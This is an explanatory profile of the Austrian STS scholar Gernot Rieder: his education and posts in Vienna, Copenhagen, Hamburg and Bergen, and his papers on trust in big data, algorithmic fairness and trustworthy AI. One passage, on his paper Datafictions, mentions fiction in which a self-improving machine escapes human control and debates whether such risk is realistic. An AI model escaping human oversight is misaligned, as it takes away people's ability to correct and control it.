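# Gernot Rieder: career and work on big data, trust in technology and algorithmic harm

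## Education, posts and collaborators

Gernot Rieder is an Austrian scholar of science and technology studies (STS). He writes about why governments and companies trust data so much, what would make artificial intelligence trustworthy, and what institutions owe to people harmed by automated decisions. He received his doctorate from the IT University of Copenhagen in 2018 and has since worked at the universities of Hamburg and Bergen. He writes most of his papers with collaborators, including several philosophers.

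### The basic terms

STS is the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. The University of Vienna's Department of Science and Technology Studies, where Rieder trained, describes how technology shapes modern life and how policy, companies and the media affect the way people produce knowledge and technology. With a speed camera, for example, an engineer asks whether it measures speed correctly, while an STS scholar also asks who chose that stretch of road, why a court accepts the photograph as proof, and how drivers change their habits once they know where the camera is. STS scholars call the camera, together with those people, organisations and rules, a sociotechnical system.

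Big data is harder to define. In the plain sense, it means very large digital data sets and the methods for analysing them, such as when a navigation app uses the movements of thousands of phones to locate traffic jams. But in his doctoral thesis, *Big Data*, Rieder (2018) recalls that when he started in early 2015, even the technical researchers at his university could not agree on a definition. Some writers defined it by the volume, velocity and variety of the data, a formula from the industry analyst Doug Laney. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who wrote a popular book on the subject, meant society's ability to use information in new ways. Others called it a movement or a buzzword. Rieder followed the researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, for whom big data combines computing power and analysis with a widespread belief that large data sets bring people closer to the truth.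 His use of the term therefore covers both the data and the promises people make about them.

Epistemology is the study of what counts as knowledge and what justifies a belief. Someone who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer believes they have a fever, but that belief is only as reliable as the thermometer and the way they use it. In much of his work, Rieder asks what justifies officials in believing the figures they read off a screen and act on.

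Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone or something, while trustworthiness is the quality in the other party that justifies that trust. A customer may trust a garage that invents repairs, and an honest garage may have no customers because the neighbours are suspicious of it. A campaign can therefore raise people's trust in a technology without making the technology any more trustworthy.

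### Training in Vienna

According to the CV at the end of his thesis, Rieder earned a bachelor's degree in journalism and communication studies at the University of Vienna in 2007. In 2013 he added a second bachelor's, in theatre, film and media studies, and a master's in Science-Technology-Society. He received all three degrees with distinction. He wrote one bachelor thesis in 2006 on internet governance and the dispute over the allocation of domain names, and another in 2007 on images and symbols in computer interfaces.

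Rieder's master's thesis, *Making Futures Public*, was about qualitative social research on nanotechnology. His supervisor was Ulrike Felt, a prominent figure in the field, who received the John Desmond Bernal Award from the Society for Social Studies of Science in June 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *Institut für Wissenschafts- und Technikforschung*. Rieder continued his interest in futures in his doctoral thesis, which is largely about what people expect of a technology and the effects of those expectations.

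None of these degrees is in philosophy, so "philosopher" fits Rieder's subjects and his co-authors better than it fits his training. This shows in his thesis, which draws on ethics and social epistemology (the study of how people gain knowledge through one another), but also on STS, literary studies and technology assessment, which examines a new technology's likely effects to inform policymakers. He acknowledged that using so many perspectives carries the risk that none goes deep enough.

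### Vienna, Copenhagen and Hamburg

Rieder's next three positions were all connected to Judith Simon, a philosopher of technology. Simon led a research project at the University of Vienna called "Epistemic Trust in Socio-Technical Epistemic Systems". Such systems are arrangements of people and machines that produce knowledge, such as search engines and online encyclopedias, and epistemic trust is the readiness to believe what they produce. Rieder was a member of the project, though his CV has no separate entry for it and his starting date is unclear. According to the author notes to a book chapter by Rieder and Simon, his membership overlapped with his doctorate. He was by then a PhD fellow in Copenhagen, where Simon was an associate professor while still leading the project in Vienna.

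In Copenhagen he belonged to the Technologies in Practice group, whose *Alumni* page on the IT University of Copenhagen site still lists his research interests from those years. They are broader than his publications suggest, and include science funding, the politics of research methods, and scientometrics (the measurement of science). He taught first on the course Reflections on IT, then co-lectured on Big Data Processes in 2016 and 2017. The Austrian Science Fund paid for the first year of his doctorate under grant P-23770. The IT University, which had given him a tuition-free stipend, then employed him until the end of the doctorate.

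Rieder submitted the thesis, *Big Data: Or, the Vision That Would Not Fade*, on 14 July 2018. Simon supervised it, and Evelyn Ruppert, Irina Shklovski and Sally Wyatt formed the examination committee. It is a cumulative thesis, with a framing essay that introduces five papers on the rise of big data and the trust that policymakers place in it. Rieder wrote three of the papers with Simon, one with the researcher Thomas Völker and one alone. Four had been published when he submitted the thesis, and the fifth was under review.

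Alongside his doctorate, Rieder was an assistant editor of *Big Data & Society* from 2014 to 2018, so he was helping to run a journal that published part of the debate he was studying. Simon was a co-editor of the journal, which published *Datatrust*, the first of their joint thesis papers, in June 2016. Such overlaps are common in young fields, and two guest editors, Andrew Iliadis and Federica Russo, were in charge of the special theme on critical data studies in which the paper appeared.

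After the doctorate, Rieder joined Simon again at Universität Hamburg, as a postdoctoral research associate in the research group Ethics in Information Technology. The group's pages don't give dates for his stay, and Universität Hamburg's *Team* page mentions him only in a photo credit. The post must fall between the summer of 2018 and the beginning of 2022, when he was already working for Bergen. He was very probably in Hamburg in 2020, because that year the journal *Internet Policy Review* published an article on algorithmic bias by Simon, Pak-Hang Wong and Rieder, and the journal's undated author profile, *Gernot Rieder*, lists Hamburg as his institution.

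The Hamburg group is unusual in being based among computer scientists, in the Department of Informatics. According to Universität Hamburg's *About EIT*, its members study topics such as surveillance, machine learning and moral responsibility in computing, and they combine ethics with epistemology, political science and feminist theory. They also want to help their colleagues in the department design new systems, and they advise policymakers. In this period Rieder became interested in the political economy of AI in welfare and continued to pursue two interests from the thesis, the roots of trust in data and computing and the history of computerisation.

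### Bergen and the CoPol project

Rieder then joined the University of Bergen as the postdoctoral fellow on the project CoPol ("Covid-19 contact tracing as Digital Politics"). Contact tracing means finding people who have been near an infected person so that they can take a test or stay at home, and many governments tried to speed it up with phone apps during the pandemic. Kjetil Rommetveit of Bergen's Centre for the Study of the Sciences and the Humanities leads the project, and the Research Council of Norway funds it.

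The central case was Norway, whose first app drew severe criticism for failing to protect users' personal data. The authorities replaced it with a version that ran on a platform from Apple and Google. In an interview for the University of Bergen's *The covid-19 pandemic*, Rommetveit said the failure was useful because researchers could study why a nationally developed app could not survive and what replaced it. The two companies argued that only they could build privacy into the technology. Rommetveit agreed, because together they controlled practically all mobile phones in the Western world, and European defenders of privacy went along mainly because they had no alternative. CoPol's researchers therefore see such an app as a question of national sovereignty as well as public health.

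The work has four parts, which cover politics and institutions, technical infrastructure, public health, and fundamental rights, according to the University of Bergen's *CoPol* page. The researchers use workshops, interviews, legal analysis and ethnography, the close observation of people at work. In June 2023, for instance, three project members met in Oslo with representatives of the data protection authority, the health ministry and other Norwegian bodies, eleven people in all. Two of Rieder's thesis examiners are also involved. Shklovski leads the part on infrastructure and design, and Ruppert sits on the advisory board, according to the *CoPol researchers* page.

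Rieder probably started at Bergen around the start of 2022, since he gave a presentation at the CoPol project's kick-off meeting in Oslo on 2 and 3 February that year. The University of Bergen's *Progress* page for the project dates his hiring to the first quarter of 2020, as does an older version, *Project activities and outputs* (2023). That date cannot be right, because Rommetveit wrote the funding application just after the first lockdown, and the university's *News archive for CoPol* places the news of the grant in April 2021. The *Progress* page lists the hiring under the heading 2022, between a meeting in February and an event in May, so "2020" is almost certainly an error for 2022.

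In March 2026, Rieder's staff page at the University of Bergen still listed him as a postdoctoral fellow. By August his title there had changed to "Guest researcher", although the biography below it, apparently not updated, still described him as a fellow. Rommetveit's Bergen profile dates CoPol from 2021 to 2025, so the fellowship probably ended with the project and Rieder kept an affiliation. "Guest researcher" is the most recent title available, and there is no readily found announcement of a later post, so it is unclear whether, or where, he now has a salaried job.

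Rieder's work from the Bergen years includes a collection of articles that he is editing for the journal *Digital Society* with Rommetveit, Nicolas Baya-Laffite and Céline Cholez, titled "Reassembling Politics through Sensory Power? Digital Contact Tracing and the Infrastructuring of Governance". The collection grew out of a panel at a Nordic STS conference in Oslo in June 2023, where Rieder contributed to one of the project's papers. The contributors met for a two-day workshop in Vienna in May 2025, at the department where he had studied, and the editors opened a public call for papers that August, with a deadline at the end of the year. He has also looked after the websites of the Austrian Association for Science and Technology Studies and of a research network called Navigating Knowledge Landscapes.

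### Collaborators

Simon is Rieder's longest-standing collaborator. She studies the ethics, epistemology and politics of digital technologies, especially AI, and edited the *Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020). She also works much more closely with government than Rieder does. According to Universität Hamburg's page *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*, she sat on the German federal government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019, was vice chair of the German Ethics Council until June 2026, and joined the European Commission's scientific panel for the AI Act that same month. Besides the three thesis papers, she and Rieder wrote two publications with Wong: the 2020 article on algorithmic bias and a chapter on trustworthy AI in *Machines We Trust* (MIT Press, 2021).

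Pak-Hang Wong is a philosopher at Hong Kong Baptist University who works on the ethics of technology. After the two papers with Simon, he and Rieder continued to write together. In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) examined what should happen after an algorithm has hurt someone. That October, they presented a short version, *When Algorithms Fail* (2025), at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The CoPol grant supported Rieder's part in it, although the subject is not closely related to contact tracing.

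Rieder is listed last on the 2020 article, first on the 2021 chapter and second on both 2025 papers. The texts don't show which contributions are his, so the arguments belong to him and his co-authors jointly.

Thomas Völker studies how researchers and citizens together produce knowledge about the future, especially in work on sustainability. In 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, where Rieder visited him. He and Rieder wrote *Datafictions*, the thesis paper on novels and films about societies ruled by measurement and prediction. Völker also has a link to Bergen through a 2025 publication with Rommetveit and others on imagined futures in the European Union's sustainability policies.

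Rommetveit studies how public authorities govern science and technology, including biometrics, genomics, smart electricity meters and, more recently, the attempt to turn legal privacy rules into engineering. His list of publications, which runs into 2026, includes no paper with Rieder, though they have the project and the *Digital Society* collection in common. Both also use the concept of the "imaginary", the STS term for a collective picture of a desirable future that guides what institutions build and fund. Rieder used it in the one thesis paper he wrote alone, on the European Commission's plans for big data, and Rommetveit has made it one of the main concepts in his research. In June 2022, a few months after Rieder arrived, the CoPol group held one of its first reading seminars on *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, the volume in which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim set out the idea.

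## Why governments and companies trust big data

In *Datatrust*, the 2016 commentary that comes first in Rieder's thesis, Rieder and Simon argued that officials rely on numbers most when their own authority is weak. The idea recurs in several of the later papers. At the time, governments in Europe and the United States were calling for "evidence-based" policy, in which officials justify a measure with data suggesting that it will work. While most critics were studying what big data might do to people, Rieder and Simon turned to the history of science to find out why officials believed in it.

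### Trust in numbers

According to the historian Steven Shapin, people in 17th-century England trusted a gentleman's word because he was politically and financially independent. In modern societies, people came to trust institutions instead, whose members they had never met but whose rules and standards they could count on.

States were already collecting figures by then, first on baptisms and burials and later on taxes and trade. But the historian Theodore Porter, whose book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) is the main source for the argument, found that administrators treated statistics as a modest supplement to their own judgement. Figures carried weight because respected officials had compiled and interpreted them, and an outsider's figures would have got little attention.

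This changed in the first half of the 20th century. After war and economic crisis, officials in democracies faced auditors, rival politicians and a suspicious public. If an official says that, in her experience, a dam is worth building, her opponents can call her biased. If she applies a published formula for costs and benefits, she can answer that anyone else would have got the same result. Officials therefore gave up some of their discretion in return for protection from criticism. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the ideal behind this "mechanical objectivity", in which a result seems more reliable the less personal judgement goes into it. Calculating machines made the ideal easier to pursue. Porter sees strict reliance on numbers as a sign of weakness, because an elite that feels secure will insist on its own judgement.

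Rieder and Simon think that big data appeals to officials for the same reason, and that it takes the ideal further. Software now analyses data as well as collecting it. Because it looks for correlations, experts and their theories seem less necessary. Phones and sensors record behaviour that nobody could measure before, and predictive programs extend the calculation to future events. All this appeals to distrusted institutions. Rieder and Simon's example is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which was one of the keenest promoters of data in politics while citizens and national governments were disputing its authority.

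The commentary is six pages long and relies on other historians' research, so it proposes a hypothesis without testing it. A test would compare secure and insecure institutions to see whether the insecure ones took up data analysis more eagerly. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, which Rieder and Simon mention in passing, fits the hypothesis badly, because it also ran a data bank even though a dictator has little need to satisfy auditors or voters. Governments may want data to control people as well as to justify themselves, and Porter's history explains only the second motive.

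### What the sellers promised

Officials picked up many of their hopes for big data from the companies that sold the technology. *A New Empiricism* (2017), by Rieder and Simon, builds on work by the geographer Rob Kitchin, who had used the phrase "new empiricism" for the belief that a large enough data set reveals the truth without any theory. Rieder and Simon read product pages, industry reports, news articles and popular books, and found four claims about the knowledge big data produces.

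One reason governments and companies trust big data is the belief that it covers everything. A pollster has to rely on a sample, but a company with enough sensors and servers can supposedly record a whole population. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli has argued that even an enormous data set can be partial. A record of every post on a social network, for example, still leaves out everyone who doesn't use the network.

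Enthusiasts also say that data "speak for themselves", so that an analyst can find useful patterns without a theory of what causes them. In 2008 Chris Anderson declared in *Wired* that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. On this view, a data scientist does not need the knowledge of a doctor or a sociologist. Critics such as the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci reply that analysts still need models and prior theory. Geoffrey Bowker, another scholar whom Rieder cites, says that data are never raw, because somebody has decided what to record and how to sort it.

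The claim of neutrality is probably the most attractive to an official who has to defend a decision. Advocates hoped that computers, having no prejudices of their own, would correct human prejudice in hiring, lending and policing. But programmers can build their prejudices into a system, and software trained on past decisions can learn the bias in those decisions. If a firm has rarely promoted women, software trained on its records may rate women lower. This can happen even when the analysts make no technical mistake, so Rieder and Simon think it is misleading to focus on a few scandals in which something went wrong.

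Finally, sellers offered certainty. The advertising company Quantcast told its customers to "Know Ahead. Act Before." But a forecast gives only a probability, so a borrower with a 70 per cent risk of default may still repay the loan. It also covers only the things its makers included in the model.

Rieder and Simon don't explain how they chose their examples or how common each claim was. They show that sellers and enthusiasts made these claims, but not how many buyers believed them. They also cite the same book by the forecaster Nate Silver once to illustrate the faith in prediction and once as an objection to it. The four claims are therefore best read as a composite that few people may have accepted in full.

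### Opacity, accountability and responsibility

Rieder and Simon are more concerned with what happens when people stop questioning numbers than with whether each claim is false. They use the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's term "black box society" for a world in which people's chances depend on scores and rankings and outsiders can't see how. They describe three problems.

Opacity means people can't find out how a system reached its result. A company may keep its code secret from competitors, or from users who would try to cheat the system. A system that learns from data may be too complex even for trained programmers to follow. The code also keeps changing. Google was altering its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, so an accurate description could soon be out of date.

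In a study published in 2014, researchers changed what almost 700,000 Facebook users saw in their news feeds to find out whether emotions spread online. Facebook apologised after an outcry but went on experimenting without much oversight. Rieder and Simon thought privacy law did little to hold organisations accountable because it relied on distinctions that big data undermines. For example, it treated personal data differently from other data, although analysts can now work out intimate facts from records that look harmless.

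Responsibility is hard to assign because many people build a system together, and a learning system may do things that none of them planned. When people complained about the phrases Google's search box suggested after their names, the company argued in its defence that an algorithm produced the suggestions without human involvement and merely reflected what others had searched for. A Japanese court ordered Google to pay, while an Italian court found that it was not liable.

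Rieder and Simon propose "epistemic vigilance" as a remedy. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues, who use it for the checks people make before they believe what others tell them. An organisation that wants people to trust its system would first have to show that the system is trustworthy. The people relying on it would need access to the data and the code, and enough skill to interpret and challenge the results. Rieder and Simon therefore want better education for policymakers, journalists and citizens, supported by binding law, voluntary codes and ethically designed software.

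Rieder and Simon's own account of opacity makes vigilance difficult. If trained programmers can't follow a learning system, a journalist with a copy of the code won't be able to either. Rieder and Simon call for tools that would make hidden processes visible, but they don't describe any. Vigilance might then have to mean testing a system's results from outside, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups, or refusing to use it where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

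### The European Commission's vision

Rieder studied the Commission's statements on big data for the third thesis paper, a 2018 book chapter. He used Google's advanced search to collect about 120 documents from 2012 to early 2017 on the Commission's website, including speeches, policy papers and blog posts.

He analysed them with grounded theory, a method in which the researcher develops an explanation from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. The researcher labels passages with short codes, such as "fear of missing out" or "saving money", and groups the codes into broader categories. Rieder then checked his themes against further documents and revised them as he went.

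He was looking for what Jasanoff and Kim call a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future. These visions can differ greatly between countries. France, for instance, made nuclear power part of its national identity, while Austria took pride in keeping it out. Officials may at first describe a future as possible and later feel obliged to bring it about.

Rieder found three narratives in the Commission's documents:

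- **Economic growth.** The Commission expected big data technology and services to grow by 40 per cent a year and to create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy, warned that Europe could be "at the table – or on the menu".
- **Better public services.** Data would make government cheaper and more efficient, for example in healthcare, traffic management and translation. To achieve this, public bodies would have to open their records to one another and to companies.
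- **Better policy decisions.** Officials would use data to deal with problems such as unemployment, migration and climate change, and would simulate the effects of a policy before adopting it.

Officials raised few concerns in the documents. The risks they did mention were mostly about privacy and security, and they expected better design to address both.

Rieder gives three reasons for this optimism. First, the Commission badly needed economic growth after the financial crisis. Second, it needed legitimacy, which is Porter's argument applied to the Commission. In autumn 2016 only 36 per cent of Europeans said they tended to trust the EU, down from 57 per cent in spring 2007. Third, officials wanted forecasts, because acting on a calculated risk is easier to justify than acting on a guess.

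The explanation is plausible, but the documents can't confirm it. Rieder did not interview any officials, and speeches promoting a policy are weak evidence of private motives. Trust fell while enthusiasm rose, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The Obama administration announced a $200 million big data programme in 2012, so the enthusiasm was not limited to the EU and its particular troubles. Rieder himself calls his collection "decidedly partial", and he gives no count of how often each narrative appears. Because he searched for the term "big data", he might have missed a Commission paper that warned about profiling without using those words.

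Rieder objects that the Commission's policy tried to make people trust digital services when it should have concentrated on making the services trustworthy. He returns to this distinction in his later work on the EU's guidelines for AI. He also doubts that citizens can protect themselves by managing their own data. Few people read privacy policies, and even skilled users can't see what companies do with their information. The same doubt applies to epistemic vigilance if individuals are supposed to practise it alone.

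Astrid Mager reached a different conclusion when she studied the EU's privacy reform. In 2017 she found that talk of fundamental rights was increasingly overshadowing the economic aims of the digital single market, the EU's plan to remove barriers to online business between its members. Rieder replied that the EU was discussing privacy law and big data separately. Neither the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 nor the accompanying directive on police and criminal justice data explicitly mentions big data. Officials could therefore defend rights in privacy law while still promoting big data as a source of growth.

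This reply reconciles the two findings, but officials did sometimes discuss data protection and big data together. Rieder takes some of his economic figures from a Commission factsheet titled "The EU Data Protection Reform and Big Data". His study examines how the Commission talked when it was promoting big data, so it can't show how much weight the Commission gave to rights in its data policy as a whole.

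Rieder thinks the separation also helped the term survive, since politicians could use it without getting into arguments about regulation. He counted 54 *New York Times* articles that mentioned big data in the first three months of 2014, 20 in the same months of 2016 and 33 in 2018. He expected the hopes behind the term to last even if the term itself disappeared, and he noted that the debate was already moving towards machine learning and AI.

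### A rival for technology assessment

In *Big Data and Technology Assessment* (2017), Rieder and Simon addressed the people who advise parliaments and governments on new technologies. They argued that big data was an unusual subject for these advisers because it could take over part of their work. An assessment office might hold a citizens' meeting to learn what people think about a technology, but a software company can offer to analyse millions of social media posts more quickly and at lower cost. Software can also calculate the most likely future, whereas the office might ask people to discuss several possible ones. Some programs go beyond advice and make decisions automatically.

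Rieder and Simon wanted technology assessors to study big data with experts from several fields, as the German project ABIDA was already doing with lawyers, economists, sociologists and others. They also wanted public consultations to have consequences, including the possibility of stopping a technology. Otherwise, they said, consultation would only manufacture consent. They advised assessors to bring data scientists into their projects and use the new methods themselves. Their evidence that these methods rival technology assessment is mostly that officials were interested in them, for example in EU-funded research on analysing opinions online. They don't show that assessment offices were losing work.

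### Fiction and advanced AI

The last paper, *Datafictions* (Rieder and Völker, 2020), considers longer-term effects, which are hard to study because they haven't happened yet. It discusses fifteen novels, stories, films and television series about societies that run on data, in five groups: surveillance, social sorting, prediction, advertising and corporate power, and technological breakdown. Rieder and Völker first submitted it to *Futures*, then published it in the *Journal of Science Communication* in January 2020.

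They chose stories that readers could connect with their own world. In the Japanese series *Psycho-Pass*, a computer system scores people on how likely they are to commit a crime, and it can order the police to kill someone who hasn't committed one. The public accepts this because it believes the system is fair and impartial, which is the kind of trust that Rieder and Simon describe in *Datatrust*. In Ken Liu's story *The Perfect Match*, people willingly hand over their data in return for an assistant that chooses their food, purchases and dates.

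Rieder and Völker recommend such stories for teaching, because a reader sees what a system does to one person's life. They also suggest that researchers use them to study which futures a society finds plausible or frightening. They found the works through newspapers, blogs and conversations with colleagues, so the selection isn't representative. They didn't test whether reading the stories changes how students think about technology.

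The thesis comes closest to AI safety in a passage of this paper about the stories Rieder and Völker left out. In the thesis version, they exclude stories about conscious machines, such as *Ex Machina*, because nobody had shown that a machine could be conscious. They add that the subject distracts from more pressing problems with AI that are already evident. To support this, they quote a 2015 headline, "Intelligent robots don't need consciousness to turn against us". The article was about the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but they don't discuss his views, and his name appears only in the web address in their reference list. The headline is also an odd choice, since it warns of a future danger and they are arguing for attention to present ones.

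They also exclude stories like *The Terminator*, in which a machine keeps improving its own intelligence until it escapes human control. They cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2017 that such visions rest on a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. They report that experts consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, "a far-off pipe dream". In their view, it is more realistic that specialised systems will spread through society and serve the interests of governments and companies.

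Chollet is the only expert they cite for this, and they don't explain his reasoning or mention anyone who disagrees. That is enough for choosing which films to discuss, but it isn't an argument against the risk. The forecast also looks less plausible now that general-purpose AI systems do skilled work in many fields. The concern about whose interests AI serves doesn't depend on the forecast, since a company can use either a general or a narrow system for its own ends.

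## Bias, trustworthy AI and the German contact-tracing app

Rieder and Simon warned in 2017 that software can learn the prejudices in its data. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that judges and parole officers in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the program's predictions were about equally accurate for every ethnic group. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder 2020) begins with this dispute because it led researchers to ask whether anyone can program fairness into an algorithm.

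### Why fairness measures conflict

To see how both sides could be right, suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants and flags those it predicts will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

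The company can call the tool fair because a flag is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag in the first group as in the second, so a journalist can call it unfair.

The tool also finds 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, so it isn't working less well for one of them. The gap comes from the different rates of reoffending. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. The share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag is then:

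*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

When *v* and *t* are both 0.8, the second and third terms multiply to 0.2 in each group. The first term is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the results are 20 and 5 per cent. If the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are wrong, no tool that finds any reoffenders can make all three measures the same in both groups.

Somebody therefore has to choose between equal rates of wrong flags and equally reliable flags. If the tool wrongly flagged 20 per cent of non-reoffenders in the second group, as it does in the first, and still found 16 reoffenders there, only half of its flags in that group would be right. If it cut wrong flags in the first group to 5 per cent of non-reoffenders and kept 80 per cent of its flags correct, it would find only 10 of the 50 reoffenders. The example also assumes that someone knows who reoffended,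 but real courts know only whom the police caught. If officers watch one group more closely, that group's figures will look worse.

### Value Sensitive Design

Simon and her co-authors turned for help to Value Sensitive Design, a method for building chosen human values into a technology during its design. Batya Friedman and others have developed the method since the mid-1990s. Designers who use it move back and forth between three kinds of investigation.

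In the conceptual investigation, designers work out which values matter and whom the technology affects, including people who never use it. For instance, a judge uses a risk assessment tool, but the defendant has more to lose from it. Designers also have to consider conflicting values, such as privacy and security.

The empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn what people care about and how they behave. These can differ. For example, a judge might describe the risk score as one factor among many but follow it in almost every case.

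In the technical investigation, designers either examine how an existing system supports or hinders a value or build a new system around one. For example, people can question or object to a score more easily when the screen lists the reasons for it than when it shows only a red or green light.

Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already applied this kind of thinking to bias in 1996. They called a computer system biased if it discriminates against people both systematically and unfairly. A bank that turns down everyone with a long record of unpaid debts is systematic, but most people wouldn't call it unfair. They also divided bias by where it comes from, and a risk tool for courts could suffer from all three kinds:

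- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the individuals who shape the system, usually without their noticing. The tool might learn from the arrest records of a police force that searched some neighbourhoods more than others.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from forcing human qualities into numbers. A designer might reduce a person's attitude to crime to a score from one to ten.
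- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, because society has changed or because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. A tool for planning parole supervision might end up in the hands of judges who decide on prison terms.

### What research on fair machine learning leaves out

By 2020 many computer scientists were trying to make algorithms fair. Some corrected the training data, some changed the algorithm, and others adjusted its results. Simon and colleagues thought these researchers often cited Value Sensitive Design but used only parts of it.

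Following Roel Dobbe and his co-authors, they complain that researchers concentrate on preexisting bias and neglect the other two kinds. Cleaner training data won't prevent the bias that arises when a tool is used by people it wasn't designed for.

Researchers also tend to present a formula for fairness as though everyone agreed on it. Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin counted more than twenty definitions in recent research on AI. The philosopher Reuben Binns found most of them thin by the standards of political philosophy, and other critics noted that they can differ from what people ordinarily mean by fairness. Simon and her co-authors therefore want philosophers, social scientists and lawyers on design teams, although they admit that this takes time and money.

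Their broadest criticism is that a fair algorithm can operate in an unfair society. Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas had warned that technical adjustments distract from the social and economic causes of inequality. For example, if poorer defendants are more likely to lose their jobs while awaiting trial, a well-balanced risk score won't change that.

People add to the problem through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without looking for other evidence, or even to ignore evidence they already have. Simon and her co-authors acknowledge that software might also correct errors in human judgement, but they conclude that better tools are not enough and that algorithms shouldn't make every decision.

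These criticisms are convincing, but the case for Value Sensitive Design as the remedy is weaker. The article gives no example of a machine-learning system that the method made fairer, and it mentions the published objections to the method only in a footnote. The method also doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute. Consulting defendants, victims and judges would show that they want different things, but someone would still have to decide between them. That decision is political, and a design team has no obvious right to make it for everyone else.

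### The EU's guidelines and the AI Act

While Simon, Wong and Rieder were studying fairness, the European Union was promoting the broader goal of trustworthy AI. The European Commission had appointed a group of 52 experts from companies, campaign groups and universities. The group's guidelines came with a checklist for applying them, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn belonged to the group. According to Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, the first draft of the guidelines, from December 2018, did much to popularise the term "trustworthy AI".

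The final 2019 version rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and why it reached a decision. The experts turned these into seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability.

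Two philosophers in the group, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, were among its harshest critics. Both complained that its few ethicists had served as a fig leaf, and Metzinger called trustworthy AI a "marketing narrative" invented by industry. He still thought the guidelines were the best basis in the world for further discussion. *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* (Rieder, Simon and Wong, 2021) addressed the disagreement over whether the guidelines were progress or a distraction from real regulation.

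Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) note in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that the guidelines inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models began that August. The critics were therefore too pessimistic if they expected ethics to take the place of law. But Article 1 lists promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes, so the EU is still trying to make AI safer and promote its use at the same time. Rieder had found the same two aims combined in the Commission's plans for big data.

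### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Metzinger also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He drew on a distinction that many philosophers make between trust and reliance. People are disappointed when a shelf they rely on collapses, but they feel betrayed when a friend they trusted to keep a promise to hold the ladder walks away. According to the philosopher Annette Baier, trust involves counting on another person's goodwill, while others say it involves counting on that person's sense of obligation. An AI system has neither, so on these accounts people can rely on it but can't trust it.

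Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this. Joanna Bryson thinks people should trust the humans behind a system, and that the law should hold those humans to account as it does carmakers. Margit Sutrop allows for trust in AI only if the AI is very like a human or if the trust is really in the people and institutions responsible for it. Mark Ryan wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

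Rieder, Simon and Wong kept the term "trustworthy AI" but broadened what "AI" refers to. In Freiman's account of the chapter, they hold that trust is more than a calculation of whether something will work, that it depends on the other party's motives, and that trust in AI makes sense only if "AI" includes the people involved. On this view, a patient can trust a diagnostic program only together with the developers, doctors and inspectors responsible for it.

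This avoids treating software as a person, but it brings back the problem of shared responsibility that Rieder and Simon described in 2017. A patient who trusts the whole arrangement may have nobody in particular to blame when it fails. Bryson's advice is more useful at that point because it leads her to look for the person or company that can be held responsible for the harm.

### Four obstacles and a culture

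Rieder and colleagues then turned from the concept to practical obstacles. According to Freiman, Rieder and colleagues require four things of a trustworthy system. It must do its job reliably. It must monitor its own limits and not overstate what it can do. It must take account of the interests and values of the people who depend on it, especially the most vulnerable. Those people also need information about how it works and what it is for, including who makes money from it.

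Programs that detect skin cancer illustrate all four. Zanotti and colleagues report that some have matched or beaten doctors in tests. However, some did significantly worse on dark skin. A good average result meets the demand for reliability only for patients like those in the test. The clinic has to know about the weakness, the developers have to care about the patients it affects, and both have to be open about it even if they lose sales.

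Three of the four requirements resemble the qualities the philosopher John Hardwig thought scientists must be able to expect of one another: competence, honesty and a sound sense of their own limits. Simon used Hardwig's list in a 2024 lecture, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz?* (Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?). The fourth, attention to the interests of the vulnerable, gives the account more moral weight than a standard for good research would have.

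According to Freiman, Rieder and his co-authors think developers could meet each requirement in principle, but doubt that anyone can sell trustworthy AI as a "ready-made label or brand". An inspector can check an error rate against a technical standard, but it is much harder to certify that a company takes its users' interests seriously. They propose a "trustworthy AI culture" instead, in which the public takes part in decisions about AI and places its trust in the democratic institutions around the products.

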